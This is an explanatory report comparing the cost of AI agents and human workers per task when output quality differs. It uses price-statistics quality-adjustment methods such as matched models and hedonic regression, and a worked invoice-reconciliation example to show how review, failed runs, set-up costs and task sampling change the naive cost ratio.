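# Comparing the Cost of AI and Human Work When Output Quality Differs

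## What a cost-per-task claim says and leaves out

A cost-per-task comparison compares the cost of having an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a piece of work with the cost of having a person do it. Companies use these comparisons to decide whether to automate, AI developers use them to sell their products, and economists use them to forecast how much human work AI will take over. The usual claim is that an AI run costs a few dollars and a worker charges many times more for the same job, so AI is that many times cheaper.

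Cost-per-task claims now cover quite demanding work. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The best system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3 a problem. Other claims cover office work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* puts the cost of an earlier model at under 1% of that of expert professionals. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), a comparison from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for two AI systems.

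### The terms of the comparison

A task is a piece of work with a definite output, such as a legal memo or a month's reconciled accounts. A job usually consists of many tasks, and AI may do some of them cheaply and be useless for others.

The AI counterpart to a human worker is usually an agent. Chandra and colleagues use the word for a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more) together with a "harness", the software that gives the model access to tools such as web search. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and the inference price is what a customer pays to run the model, usually per million tokens. eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans* gives a price of $4.00 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's latest leading model. At that rate, a customer pays $2 for the model to read half a million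 tokens, plus a separate charge for any text it writes.

A buyer cannot work out what a task will cost from the inference price alone, because agents call the model repeatedly as they plan, use tools and look at the results. In Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), the analyst Jim Schneider compares an agent's work to a simple chatbot request multiplied 10, 20 or 50 times. According to usage data reported by eWeek, agents consume about five times as many tokens as people who use models directly. The bill grows less than fivefold because about 85% of the usage involves cached inputs, which are text stored from an earlier call. In this report, cost per task means the cost of one attempt at a task, whether or not the output is usable.

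For human work, the wage rate is what an employer pays the worker for an hour. The all-in cost of that hour is higher because it also includes benefits and overhead such as office space and management. In *Can Agents Use a Computer Yet?*, Serafini, Amble and Zhou (2026) start from a median wage of $20.59 an hour for American customer service representatives and estimate an all-in cost of $30 to $45 an hour for back-office staff. They compare this with $6 to $8 an hour for an agent that operates a computer screen. The three write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and they took the agent figure from a founder's estimate and checked it against token prices.

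An hour is a poor unit here, though. Serafini and colleagues also report that a task which takes a person two to three minutes can take an agent eight to ten. At the middle of each range, nine minutes of the agent cost $1.05 and two and a half minutes of the worker cost about $1.56. Hour for hour the agent is about five times cheaper, while for the task itself it is only a third cheaper. (The gap widens again where ordinary code can take over the repetitive steps, which is how the better systems work.)

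People care about these ratios largely because of substitution, the shift of work from people to AI as their relative cost changes. Damian Saccocio and Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argue that firms will hand over work when AI is cheaper than a person, whatever a demonstration suggests it can do. A falling price alone is a poor basis for forecasting that shift. Poleg, in *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn’t*, charts the price of computing power since 2010 against the cost of employing people, and warns that the two "are not task-equivalent units", so the gap between them does not measure whether machines can replace workers. A price per task seems safer because both sides refer to the same job, but the results may still differ.

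### The naive ratio

The cost ratio is the AI cost divided by the human cost of the same work. It is naive if it compares only the AI bill with the wage bill. The word "naive" comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on office tasks that professionals from 44 occupations drew from their own work. *GDPval* instead divides human cost by AI cost, and calls the ratio naive because it ignores differences in quality and the time needed to put an output to use.

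On 220 of these tasks, an expert's work cost $361 on average, and GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper. Patwardhan and colleagues then calculated the cost of having an expert review each AI output and do the task from scratch whenever the output falls short. Review took 109 minutes on average and cost $86. Graders preferred GPT-5's output to the human one only 39% of the time, so the expert would still have to do most of the tasks. With review and redone work included, using GPT-5 was only 1.18 times cheaper than having the expert work alone.

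The models in that calculation date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones win far more often. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. The problem with how the naive ratio ranked the models is less dated. GPT-4o, the weakest of the four, looked best, at 5,172 times cheaper than the expert. Once Patwardhan and colleagues counted review and redone work, using GPT-4o cost more than having the expert do the work unaided, and the ranking of the four models reversed completely.

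The figure of 1.18 has faults, some of which favor the human. The calculation treats every output that did not win as worthless, but when other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often rated them "acceptable but subpar". It also leaves out the review that a professional's work normally gets and the chance that this work is bad too. It favors the AI by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which is how the experts classified roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

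OpenAI's later figure of under 1% can hardly include the cost of human oversight, because in the 2025 data a single expert review came to 24% of the cost of doing the task. Yet the company says the model can help "when paired with human oversight".

A naive ratio treats both outputs as worth the same to the buyer, even if nobody states that assumption. This can mislead even when the two costs are nearly equal. Opus Research's *AI Economics Get Awkward in the Contact Center* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that an AI agent in a call center costs $92.90 a day against $90 for a person, while a coding agent costs $13.39 against about $300 for a developer. Opus Research objects that the two call-center agents "aren't interchangeable units", because the person may understand a half-explained problem and a cheap call is poor value if the customer has to call again.

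The assumption can also make AI look too expensive. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, has said that computing costs his team far more than its employees do. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*, takes this as a sign that AI can cost more than human workers. That may be true, but the remark only compares two budget items. To judge whether the AI is expensive, one would need to know what people would have charged for the work that the computing did.

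### How the buyer learns what the output is worth

How much harm the assumption does depends on how easily the buyer can see quality.

Some outputs are easy to check. If a column of figures has to balance, anyone can see whether it does, and a buyer who gets a bad one throws it away and pays for another run. In such cases the naive cost ratio is close to right. The physics test was also easy to check, because Chandra and colleagues asked for problems with known solutions that were simple to verify and hard to guess. But a physicist who pays the same agent $3 to answer a new question has no answer key and must find another way to check the result.

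A legal memo may read well whether or not the cases it cites support its conclusion, so another lawyer has to read those cases to check it. Experts in GDPval needed 109 minutes to review work that took 404 minutes to produce, so Serafini and colleagues overstate the case when they write that "if a person reviews every output, no labor was saved". Still, review took more than a quarter of the original time, which is a large cost to omit from a total that otherwise comes to a dollar or two.

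The quality of other work shows only later. Suppose an agent advises a factory to put off replacing a pump bearing. Nobody can tell whether the advice was good until months later, when the pump fails or doesn't. Serafini and colleagues describe an agent that files an insurance claim and sees the screen confirm receipt. Two days later an adjuster phones to check a policy number, which a person would have settled in thirty seconds, but the agent never learns of the call and the claim stalls. A review on the day of filing would not have caught this, because the adjuster had not yet called.

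Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, describes search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge before purchase, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only afterwards. Phillip Nelson drew that distinction in 1970. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality buyers may not know even after purchase. Their typical example, according to *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), was repair work: the car runs again, but the owner cannot tell whether it needed everything on the invoice. Much professional work is similarly hard for buyers to judge, whether a person or an AI does it. The problem therefore predates AI, and a cost comparison cannot solve it by using price to stand in for quality.

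### The invoice example

This report uses one example throughout. A company has to reconcile a batch of supplier invoices by matching each one to an order and a delivery and flagging any discrepancies. A worker does the batch in one hour, at an all-in cost of $60. An AI run costs $2, so the naive ratio of AI cost to human cost is 1 to 30.

This batch involves all three kinds of quality. Anyone can see at a glance whether the totals balance. A colleague can pull the paperwork to check whether the agent matched an ambiguous line to the right order. Some errors, though, can go unnoticed. Serafini and colleagues describe an agent that copies payment terms from a contract and misreads "net 60" (payment due in sixty days) as "net 30". The record looks plausible, and nobody notices until an invoice goes out wrong. In this batch, the same mistake would lead the company to pay a supplier a month early,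 and it might never find out.

The $2 leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Some runs will break off halfway or return a batch that does not balance, and the company still pays for them. It also leaves out the cost of having a person review the output before the company uses it, and of rework when the review finds a problem.

The amount of review needed depends on whether failures are limited to particular kinds of task. Saccocio and Thompson report a study in which experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and the most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. They point out that a model with that record may do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it may succeed at any given task only some of the time. If the agent fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, for example, the company can give those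 to the worker and stop checking the rest, but if it fails at random, someone has to check every batch.

Review will miss some errors. These escaped errors do their damage later, like the early payment. The worker makes errors too, so paying $60 for an hour of work does not guarantee a correct batch. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) accounts for the worker's errors in a mathematical model of a worker who can pass tasks to an AI system. The worker and the AI each have their own probability of success, and a worker who catches the AI's error and redoes the task can also get it wrong.

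Even two error-free batches may differ in value. The worker may have added a note on why a supplier keeps overcharging, or the agent may have finished overnight, in time for an early-payment discount.

Most of these items raise the cost of the AI batch, but the worker's errors raise the cost of the human one, and the remaining difference in value can favor either. The true ratio is probably less favorable to AI than 1 to 30. Finding it requires comparing the cost per usable result on each side. A usable result is an output that the buyer accepts for its purpose after any checking and repair. Its cost is the buyer's total spending on attempts, checking and rework, plus the expected damage from errors, divided by the number of usable results. The ratio of two such costs is an adjusted ratio. Saccocio and Thompson similarly advise business leaders to include review and correction in the cost.

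### An old problem in price statistics

Statisticians who measure inflation have long dealt with this difficulty. Suppose a shop replaces a $40 pair of boots with a $30 pair. If the new boots are as good as the old ones, boots have become 25% cheaper. But if the old pair lasted two years and the new pair lasts one, the cost per year of wear has risen from $20 to $30, so boots have become 50% more expensive. A statistician who compared only the price tags would record a 25% fall in both cases.

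If a company switches from a worker who reconciles its invoices for $60 to an AI run that costs $2, some of the $58 difference may be a real saving, and some may reflect a worse reconciliation. Statisticians call removing the part of a price difference that comes from product quality "quality adjustment".

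## How statistical agencies separate price from quality

A price index measures how the cost of a fixed set of purchases changes over time. Suppose a household buys ten loaves of bread at $2 and three chickens at $10, for a total of $50. A year later bread costs $2.20 and chicken still costs $10, so the same basket costs $52. If the index was 100 in the first year, it is now 104. This is a Laspeyres index, the traditional kind, which prices the first period's purchases in both periods. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the Consumer Price Index (CPI), which covers what households buy, and the Producer Price Index (PPI), which covers what domestic producers charge.

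Calculating the CPI requires comparing prices for the same items over time, but shops stop selling some of them. The National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002) estimates from 1995 data that about 4% of CPI price quotations in an average month involved a replacement for an item no longer sold. The annual replacement rate was about 30%. For every replacement, someone at the BLS has to judge how much of the price difference between the old and new items reflects quality.

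### Matching, linking and production costs

A matched-model index avoids judging quality differences by using only products on sale in both periods. Statisticians calculate each product's price change and average the results. Quality cannot distort the comparison, because each product is compared with itself, but the index leaves out products that have just entered or left the market.

Pakes (2003), in *A Reconsideration of Hedonic Price Indexes with an Application to PC's*, argues that the products that leave the market tend to be the ones that newer products have made obsolete, so their market value has fallen more than average. An average over the surviving products therefore understates the fall in prices. In Pakes's data on personal computers from 1995 to 1999, only about 15% of the machines on sale in one year were still on sale the next. Matched-model indexes for these machines barely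 changed, while indexes that estimated a price for the missing machines fell by 15.6% to 17.6% a year on average.

Linking brings the new product into the index without comparing its price with the old one's. If both are on sale in the same month, the statistician uses the old product's price changes up to that month and the new product's price changes afterwards. The index leaves out the gap between the two prices, which treats the whole gap as a difference in quality. For the $40 boots that a shop replaced with a $30 pair, linking records no price change, whether the new pair lasts as long or only half as long.

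If the two products were never on sale together, the agency also has to assume how prices changed in between, for example that they moved like those of similar products. Pakes objects that neither version adjusts for differences in "utility per dollar". A new product may win customers because it is better value, and linking leaves that gain out. Williams, in *Twenty-one years of adjustments for quality change*, found that explicit quality adjustments had only a modest effect on the CPI, while replacing items and filling in missing price changes had a large one.

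Statisticians can also value a change in quality at what it cost to produce. Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality adjusting PPI microprocessors*, give the simple example of a table that a manufacturer starts making in oak instead of maple. If the oak adds $50 to the production cost and the table's selling price rises from $400 to $470, the statistician treats $50 of the increase as quality and the other $20 as a price rise of 5%. As of August 2025, BLS used cost-based adjustments for cars and personal computers. The approach works badly when a product improves without costing more to make. If a new design doubled a chip's speed at no extra production cost, the quality adjustment would be zero.

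### Hedonic regression

Hedonic regression gets the value of quality from market prices. A regression is a statistical method for fitting a line through data, and this one relates the prices of many products to their characteristics. Andrew Court applied the idea to cars in 1939, and Zvi Griliches revived it in 1961. A common version pools products from two or more periods and fits the equation

log p = a + b·(quality) + d_t

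Here p is the price of a product. The constant a is the log price in the first period of a product whose quality measure is zero. The coefficient b is how much the log price rises when quality rises by one unit. If the regression includes several characteristics, each has its own coefficient. The time dummy, d_t, is zero in the first period and has a single value for all products in period t, so it captures the change in price that quality does not explain. The quality-adjusted price change is e^(d_t) − 1. Actual prices differ from the regression's predictions, and the residual is the difference between a product's actual and predicted log price.

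The following three-product market shows how far apart the methods can be.

| Quality | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | not on sale |
| 2 | $20 | $20 |
| 4 | $40 (old model) | $20 (new model) |
| 8 | not on sale | $40 |

Only the quality-2 product is on sale in both periods, and its price does not change, so the matched-model index shows 0%. The average price rises 14%, from $23.33 to $26.67.

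The hedonic regression uses the logs of both price and quality. The arithmetic is easiest in doublings, counted from a price of $10 and a quality of 1. In period 1, the three qualities are 0, 1 and 2 doublings above the baseline, and so are their prices. In period 2, the qualities are 1, 2 and 3 doublings above it, and the prices are 1, 1 and 2.

To find b, we measure how far each product's quality and price are above or below their averages for that period, and multiply the two differences. The results add up to 2 in period 1 and 1 in period 2. The squared quality differences add up to 2 in each period. So b = (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75, which means a doubling of quality goes with a price about 68% higher.

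The time dummy follows from the averages. Between the periods, average quality rose by one doubling, which on its own should have raised prices by 0.75 of a doubling. They actually rose by a third of one. The difference, 1/3 − 3/4, is −5/12 of a doubling, or −0.289 in natural logs. Since e^(−0.289) is 0.749, quality-adjusted prices fell by about 25%. (In its own models for microprocessors, BLS also corrects for a small bias that comes from working in logs. That correction would change the answer here to 24%.)

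The 25% fall is less reliable than it looks because the equation uses one value of b for both periods. In period 1 price was proportional to quality, so b was 1, while in period 2 alone it was 0.5. If the statistician fits a separate line for each period, pricing the period-1 products on the period-2 line gives an average fall of 11%, and pricing the period-2 products on the period-1 line gives a fall of 37%. The shared coefficient gives a figure between the two. Pakes objects to time dummies for this reason. For personal computers, the value of the characteristics changed so much from year to year that holding it constant smoothed out real differences between years.

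The quality-2 product's price is also questionable. In period 2 it costs $20, the same as a product twice as good. Few informed buyers would still choose it, so $20 may be a list price at which few units sell. Without it, the two remaining period-2 products both cost $5 per unit of quality, down from $10 in period 1, and the regression gives a fall of 50%.

### Televisions and microprocessors

The BLS mostly uses hedonic coefficients to adjust one replacement at a time. In an example from its *Frequently Asked Questions about Hedonic Quality Adjustment in the CPI*, a store stops selling a 27-inch tube television priced at $250, and the BLS replaces it with a 42-inch plasma television priced at $1,250, which is 400% more.

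The BLS asks what the plasma set would have cost in the previous period. In its regression, plasma adds 0.725 to the log price compared with a tube, and high definition adds 0.221 compared with the older set's resolution. The larger screen accounts for most of the rest, and the total is about 1.68. Since e^1.68 is about 5.4, the estimated earlier price is $1,345.02. Compared with that, $1,250 is a fall of 7.1%. (The BLS explains the plasma coefficient as a price about 70% higher, but e^0.725 is 2.06, so plasma slightly more than doubles the price. A log coefficient is close to a percentage only when it is small.)

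The matched-model method failed on a large scale for microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main calculations. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, studied the prices that Intel, the dominant producer, posted for desktop chips from 2000 to 2013. At first, Intel cut the price of every chip within a year of launch, but it did so for only about 20% of the chips launched from 2010 to 2012. A matched-model index averages the price changes of existing chips, so it changed little once those prices stopped moving. New chips still offered better performance for the money, but the index did not include that improvement.

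| Average yearly fall in chip prices | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI (matched models) | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| Hedonic index using performance | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| Hedonic index using technical characteristics | 41% | 18% | 14% |

Four years of 6% annual declines reduce prices by 22%, while four years of 42% annual declines reduce them by almost 89%. In the first period, though, the matched-model index fell faster than the hedonic ones, so its error is not always in the same direction.

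Byrne and colleagues distrusted the official figure because the average posted price of newly launched chips fell by 11% a year over the whole period, with no sign of a slowdown near the end. The chips were also getting better, so any adjustment for quality would have to make that fall steeper.

Byrne and colleagues could not tell why Intel's posted prices had stopped moving. Intel may have kept charging full price for old chips, in which case few people would have bought them, or it may have given large customers unlisted discounts, in which case those buyers paid less than the posted price. Because old list prices would be misleading either way, they used only the first four quarters of each chip's prices. When they included later prices as well, the estimated yearly price decline from 2009 to 2013 shrank from 42% to 27%. Sales figures for each chip would have shown how much weight to give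 the old prices, but Intel did not publish them.

The choice of quality measure mattered even more than the choice of prices. Earlier hedonic studies had used technical characteristics such as clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip performs each second. After 2004, heat stopped Intel from raising clock speeds, so it improved its chips in other ways, such as by putting several processing cores on each. The regression on technical characteristics included the number of cores, but its estimate of chip quality still followed clock speed closely and hardly rose. Byrne and colleagues preferred scores from standard tests that time a chip on real tasks such as word processing and speech recognition, because these scores measure the performance users get, regardless of how engineers achieved it. Only about half the chips had published scores, but price trends were similar for chips with and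 without scores.

BLS's *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* announced a change of method for desktop microprocessors, starting with the data for January 2018. *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* (Adams and Sawyer, 2024) still describes a market where prices change mainly when new chips replace old ones, so the underlying problem remains.

### What the method assumes

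*Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets* (Rosen, 1974) sets out the standard theory of hedonic prices. It treats each product as a bundle of characteristics that everyone can measure objectively. Buyers may disagree about what an extra inch of screen is worth, but they agree on the screen's size. The theory also assumes that there are so many products that buyers can get nearly any combination of characteristics, and that no single buyer or seller can move the market price. In such a market, a seller who offers less than a rival at the same price finds no customers, so price follows quality.

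If buyers cannot see a characteristic, such as a garage's honesty, the pressure on prices to reflect it disappears, and a dishonest garage can charge as much as an honest one. A regression on garage prices would then give honesty a coefficient of about zero, which would describe the market correctly but badly understate what honesty is worth.

The market must also price the characteristic for the regression to measure its value. Buyers may see a difference and still pay the same because of a flat fee, a regulation or an old contract. In that case, too, the regression assigns no value to the characteristic.

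Finally, the regression has to include the characteristics that matter, or others that move closely with them. BLS economists tested this on televisions, using prices from one national retailer. From January 2021 to June 2023, a hedonic index that used only listed characteristics fell by 12.6%. A second version also used the residuals, because a set that costs more than its listed features predict may have some unlisted advantage, such as a better picture. New televisions tended to start with such a premium and lose it as they aged. This version fell by 19.5%, while the official CPI for televisions fell by 15.3%.

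The economists preferred the larger fall and had some evidence for it. Adding more listed features to the simpler regression made its index fall faster, which suggests that short feature lists leave out real improvements. But part of the premium may come from early buyers who will pay extra for anything new, in which case some of the additional fall reflects a change in who is buying.

When data on some characteristics are missing, an agency can drop the list of characteristics and give every product its own dummy variable, which stands for everything about the product, listed or not. *Quality Adjustment, Hedonic Regressions and the Extension Problem* (Diewert and Shimizu, 2026) applies this approach to laptop sales in Japan. The approach requires products to stay on sale long enough to have prices in more than one period. In the three-product market, only the quality-2 product does so, and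 the method gives 0%, the same as matched models. If every product were new in every period, nobody could estimate the equation.

### What a hedonic index measures

Rosen showed that the coefficient b usually doesn't measure what quality is worth to buyers. In period 1 of the example, moving from quality 2 to quality 4 cost $20. The people who bought quality 4 thought the improvement was worth at least $20, and the people who stayed with quality 2 thought it was worth less, but the price difference doesn't show how much anyone in either group would have paid. It also depends on what sellers could produce and at what cost. The price line describes one side of the market only in special cases. If all buyers were alike, it would show what they were willing to pay, and if all sellers were alike, it would show their costs.

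Diewert and Shimizu instead derive their equation from buyers' preferences alone. They assume that everyone in the market faces the same prices and values the products in the same fixed proportions. They call these assumptions strong, but defend them as needed to connect a hedonic regression to the usefulness of the product.

Pakes drops Rosen's assumption of perfect competition, because firms that spend money on developing new products need to charge more than the cost of making them. Price is marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) plus a markup that depends on which rival products are on sale. When a faster chip appears, the previously fastest machines lose much of their markup, and the price of speed changes even if buyers value speed as much as before. Coefficients can therefore jump or change sign from one year to the next without there being an error. Some did in the computer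 data, although the price index hardly depended on which characteristics Pakes included.

What the index does provide, under fairly weak conditions, is a limit. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the prices that the regressions predict for a product with characteristics x in periods 1 and 2. A buyer who chose x₁ in period 1 would need an extra

h₂(x₁) − h₁(x₁)

to buy the same thing in period 2. Suppose a quality-4 product costs $40 in the first period and $20 in the second. The extra is −$20, so someone could take $20 from the buyer and leave that person able to afford the same quality as before. The buyer may do better still by choosing something else, such as a quality-8 product that did not exist earlier. The true cost of staying equally well off has therefore fallen by at least as much as the hedonic calculation shows, and possibly by much more. Pakes warns that the distance can be large, because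 the index leaves out the gains of people who value a new product far above its price, as well as the benefit of having more variety.

Demand-based indexes estimate those gains from what people buy as well as from prices. If a new product quickly takes a large share of spending, buyers must find it good value, and the index falls. To calculate how far it falls, the economist has to assume a mathematical form for buyers' preferences and estimate how readily they switch between products.

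Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Adjustment at Scale*, compared hedonic and demand-based price indexes using sales records for food and for goods such as headphones, coffee makers and work shoes. Their hedonic indexes showed annual inflation 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points lower than a traditional Laspeyres index, and the most ambitious demand-based index showed it 3.2 to 12.4 points lower. But that demand-based index changed greatly depending on how they defined a product that stays on the market, and the simplest definition often produced implausibly low inflation. The hedonic results changed little when the method was slightly altered. For food, the researchers had only abbreviated text descriptions, so they trained neural networks to predict prices from the text. This suggests that a hedonic index doesn't need a neat table of product characteristics if there are enough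 sales to learn from.

### When the product is a person's work

Statistical agencies mostly do not adjust the prices of services for quality. The BLS list from August 2025 has hedonic adjustments for televisions, telephones, refrigerators and men's suits, but no quality adjustment for legal services, tax preparation and accounting, doctors, haircuts or lessons. Software has none either. The PPI covers cloud computing, but in 2023 the BLS was still exploring ways to adjust it for quality.

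Part of the difficulty is that wages rarely depend on the quality of each piece of work. The company in the invoice example pays $60 for a batch whether the worker makes three mistakes or none. Suppose it employs a second person at the same wage who makes twice as many mistakes. A regression of price on accuracy would give a coefficient of zero, even though the company would pay to avoid the mistakes. In Rosen's market, the less accurate worker would have to charge less. But an employer who cannot count the errors has no basis for demanding a lower rate, and one who can count them may still have to follow a pay scale.

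Before hiring, an employer can mostly observe descriptions of the worker, such as a degree, a job title or ten years of experience. Like a chip's clock speed, these are inputs. They may go with good work on average, but a person with an impressive record can still reconcile a batch of invoices badly. Scores on the finished work would be a better measure, as performance scores were for chips, but they are much harder to get because nobody runs a standard test on each batch.

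Matched models work no better, because workers rarely do exactly the same work twice. For example, someone who checks invoices sees different ones each month and learns which suppliers tend to overcharge. A statistician who matched on job title would treat a raise for that extra skill as pure inflation. Giving each worker a dummy variable would not help, because the worker's skill changes over time.

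Employers care who does the work, which contradicts another of Rosen's assumptions, that buyers are indifferent to the seller as long as the characteristics are the same. Employers pay for someone who knows the business, asks when an instruction makes no sense and can take responsibility afterwards, but data sets seldom record these qualities. If a statistician pooled human and AI work in one regression, with a dummy for AI in place of the time dummy, the AI dummy's coefficient would combine any real saving with the effect of every such difference missing from the data.

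Rosen also assumes that buyers cannot combine cheap products to get the equivalent of an expensive one, which holds better for people than for machines. Two six-foot cars cannot replace a twelve-foot car, and two mediocre lawyers cannot replace a good one. But when an output is easy to check, a company can run a cheap AI agent ten times and keep the best result, so the quality of a single run is a poor guide to what the buyer can get for the money.

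Even Pakes's limit becomes less reliable. It is most reliable when buyers can still get the old product or something close to it. It can fail when a product that only some customers preferred disappears and nothing similar replaces it. If a firm replaces its accountants with an AI service, clients who wanted to talk to an accountant may be worse off, no matter how much the price of the accounts has fallen.

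## Choosing comparable work and pricing both sides

Markets for human work seldom put a price on quality, so a buyer cannot use a regression to estimate the value of a better output. The comparison has to start by having a person and an AI system do the same tasks and adding up what each side cost. How one defines the tasks, picks the sample and decides which costs to count can change the cost ratio by a large factor.

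### The unit of work

Tokens have an exact public price, but they measure text, and the amount of text behind a finished piece of work varies enormously. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reports that from November 2025 to June 2026, median AI use, measured in output tokens, grew to 56 times its earlier level in the company's research department and 13 times in its legal department. The legal department's increase doesn't mean that its lawyers completed 13 times as many contracts.

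The price per attempt understates the cost of a usable result when some attempts fail. If half of an agent's $2 runs produce nothing usable, each usable result costs $4, plus the cost of checking the output.

A price or success rate per task hides size. Suppose a worker has nine tasks of ten minutes each and one that takes eight and a half hours. An agent that can do only the nine short ones does 90% of the tasks and 15% of the work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deals with this by weighting tasks by human working time. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026 on that index, up from under 1% in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. (Some of the ratings behind the index came from Claude.)

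The Remote Labor Index uses finished projects because they are closest to what a client buys. Finished projects also show whether the parts fit together. But a project that needs one more hour of work counts as a failure, just like one that is useless throughout, even though the first is worth much more to a company that has someone to finish it.

The last common unit is the hour of human-equivalent work. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, uses it to define a model's "time horizon". In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a model had a 50% success rate. For OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of early 2025, that length was about 110 minutes. Models have improved rapidly since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues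 (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Multiplying a model's time horizon by a wage is not a reliable way to price its work, because the model fails at half the tasks of that length and the horizon depends heavily on what counts as a success. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR flagged the model's behavior in some of its attempts. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, dropping them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. At $100 an hour, a task as long as the horizon would be worth $1,130 under the first rule and over $27,000 under the third. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

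An "agent-workday" is eight hours of software running time. OpenAI's researchers averaged 5.7 agent-workdays per day in October 2026. An agent that spends all night on a problem it cannot solve adds as much to that figure as one that does useful work for the same time.

When a company is deciding whether to buy an AI system, the most practical unit of comparison is usually the task as the company would assign it to a person. If the company also records how long a person needs for each task, it can later weight the results by time.

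### Which tasks enter the sample

Researchers want tasks that they can give to many workers in identical form and grade easily, and such tasks also tend to suit AI. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, each task came with written instructions, the necessary files and a program that checked the result. The researchers left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents working alone. That makes sense for an experiment, but people who reconcile accounts also spend part of their week finding out what their manager meant and who has a missing delivery note.

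An agent's result can depend on who supplies the context. In one of their runs, an agent called Manus failed a data analysis task because it could not navigate the file drive. When a person collected the files first, Manus produced a correct spreadsheet and completed the analysis 68.7% faster than a person working alone. A test that had given the agent the files from the start would have recorded a success but left out the time the person spent collecting them.

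A sample can also make AI look worse than it would in practice. The ChatGPT agent in the same experiment had trouble accessing the test's websites, which the researchers attributed to security and login restrictions. A company planning to use the agent would probably solve that problem in the first week.

The researchers established that five broad skills, such as writing and data analysis, turn up in 71.9% of the daily activities in 287 occupations. Their estimate that their 16 tasks represent those occupations and activities is a stronger claim. Two of the tasks, a job description and a quarterly financial report, stand in for all writing. Both follow a set structure, and the researchers warn that much other writing does not.

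A company can avoid most of these problems by drawing tasks at random from its own records. In the invoice example, it would pick batches from the past year, including the one with the missing paperwork, and give the agent only what the worker had. A sample of the work employees already give to AI would not be representative, because they presumably chose tasks they expected the AI to complete successfully.

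### What the human side costs

The human price can be the wage, the all-in cost, or a freelancer's price, which also has to cover unpaid hours spent looking for clients. In the invoice example, the worker's wage might be $40, the all-in cost is $60, and a freelancer might charge $75. Against a $2 AI run, the naive ratio is then 1 to 20, 1 to 30 or 1 to 37.5, depending on which human price the comparison uses.

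The right price for the human work depends on what the company would do without AI. If it would hire a freelancer, the cost is the freelancer's price plus the cost of the time spent finding and briefing that person. If an employee would do the work, the employee's all-in cost is a better guide in the long run. In the short run it can overstate the saving, since freeing one hour of a salaried worker's week does not reduce payroll or rent, and the company gains only if the worker has something else useful to do.

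The time and the hourly rate must also come from workers of the same skill level. Kwa and colleagues timed people with relevant expertise, and OpenAI estimates how long its users' requests would take an "experienced human". Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 80.6% of sampled individual users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had made at least one request estimated to take such a person more than 30 minutes. Suppose an experienced bookkeeper charges $90 an hour and reconciles the invoice batch in half an hour, for $45, while the ordinary worker takes an hour and charges $60. Multiplying the expert's time by the ordinary worker's rate gives $30, which is less than either would charge for the job, and the reverse gives $90, which is more than either would charge.

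### What the AI side costs

An AI bill starts with tokens, including those used in failed runs. Many agents also need paid tools, such as web search, licensed software or a rented virtual computer. Somebody has to connect the agent to the company's systems and test it before the first run, then write instructions, sometimes for every task.

Suppose that one in five of the $2 invoice runs stops before finishing, so each completed run costs $2.50. Set-up and integration cost $3,000, which adds another $2.50 a batch if the company processes 100 batches a month for a year. If a worker paid $60 an hour spends five minutes preparing instructions for each batch, that adds $5. The total is $10 a batch, before the cost of checking the output, and the ratio of AI to human cost rises from 1 to 30 to 1 to 6.

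The cost per batch depends heavily on volume. If the company had only 100 batches, set-up would cost $30 a batch and the total would be $37.50, a ratio of 1 to 1.6. If it could reuse one set of instructions for the whole year, the cost per batch at the higher volume would fall to about $5. The costs in a developer's demonstration and at a small firm can therefore differ by a factor of ten even when both are calculated correctly.

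Hiring a person also has start-up costs. A new employee needs training, a desk and an explanation of how the company handles invoices. A fair comparison counts start-up costs for both the AI and the human, or counts only the difference between them.

### Sixteen tasks done by people and by agents

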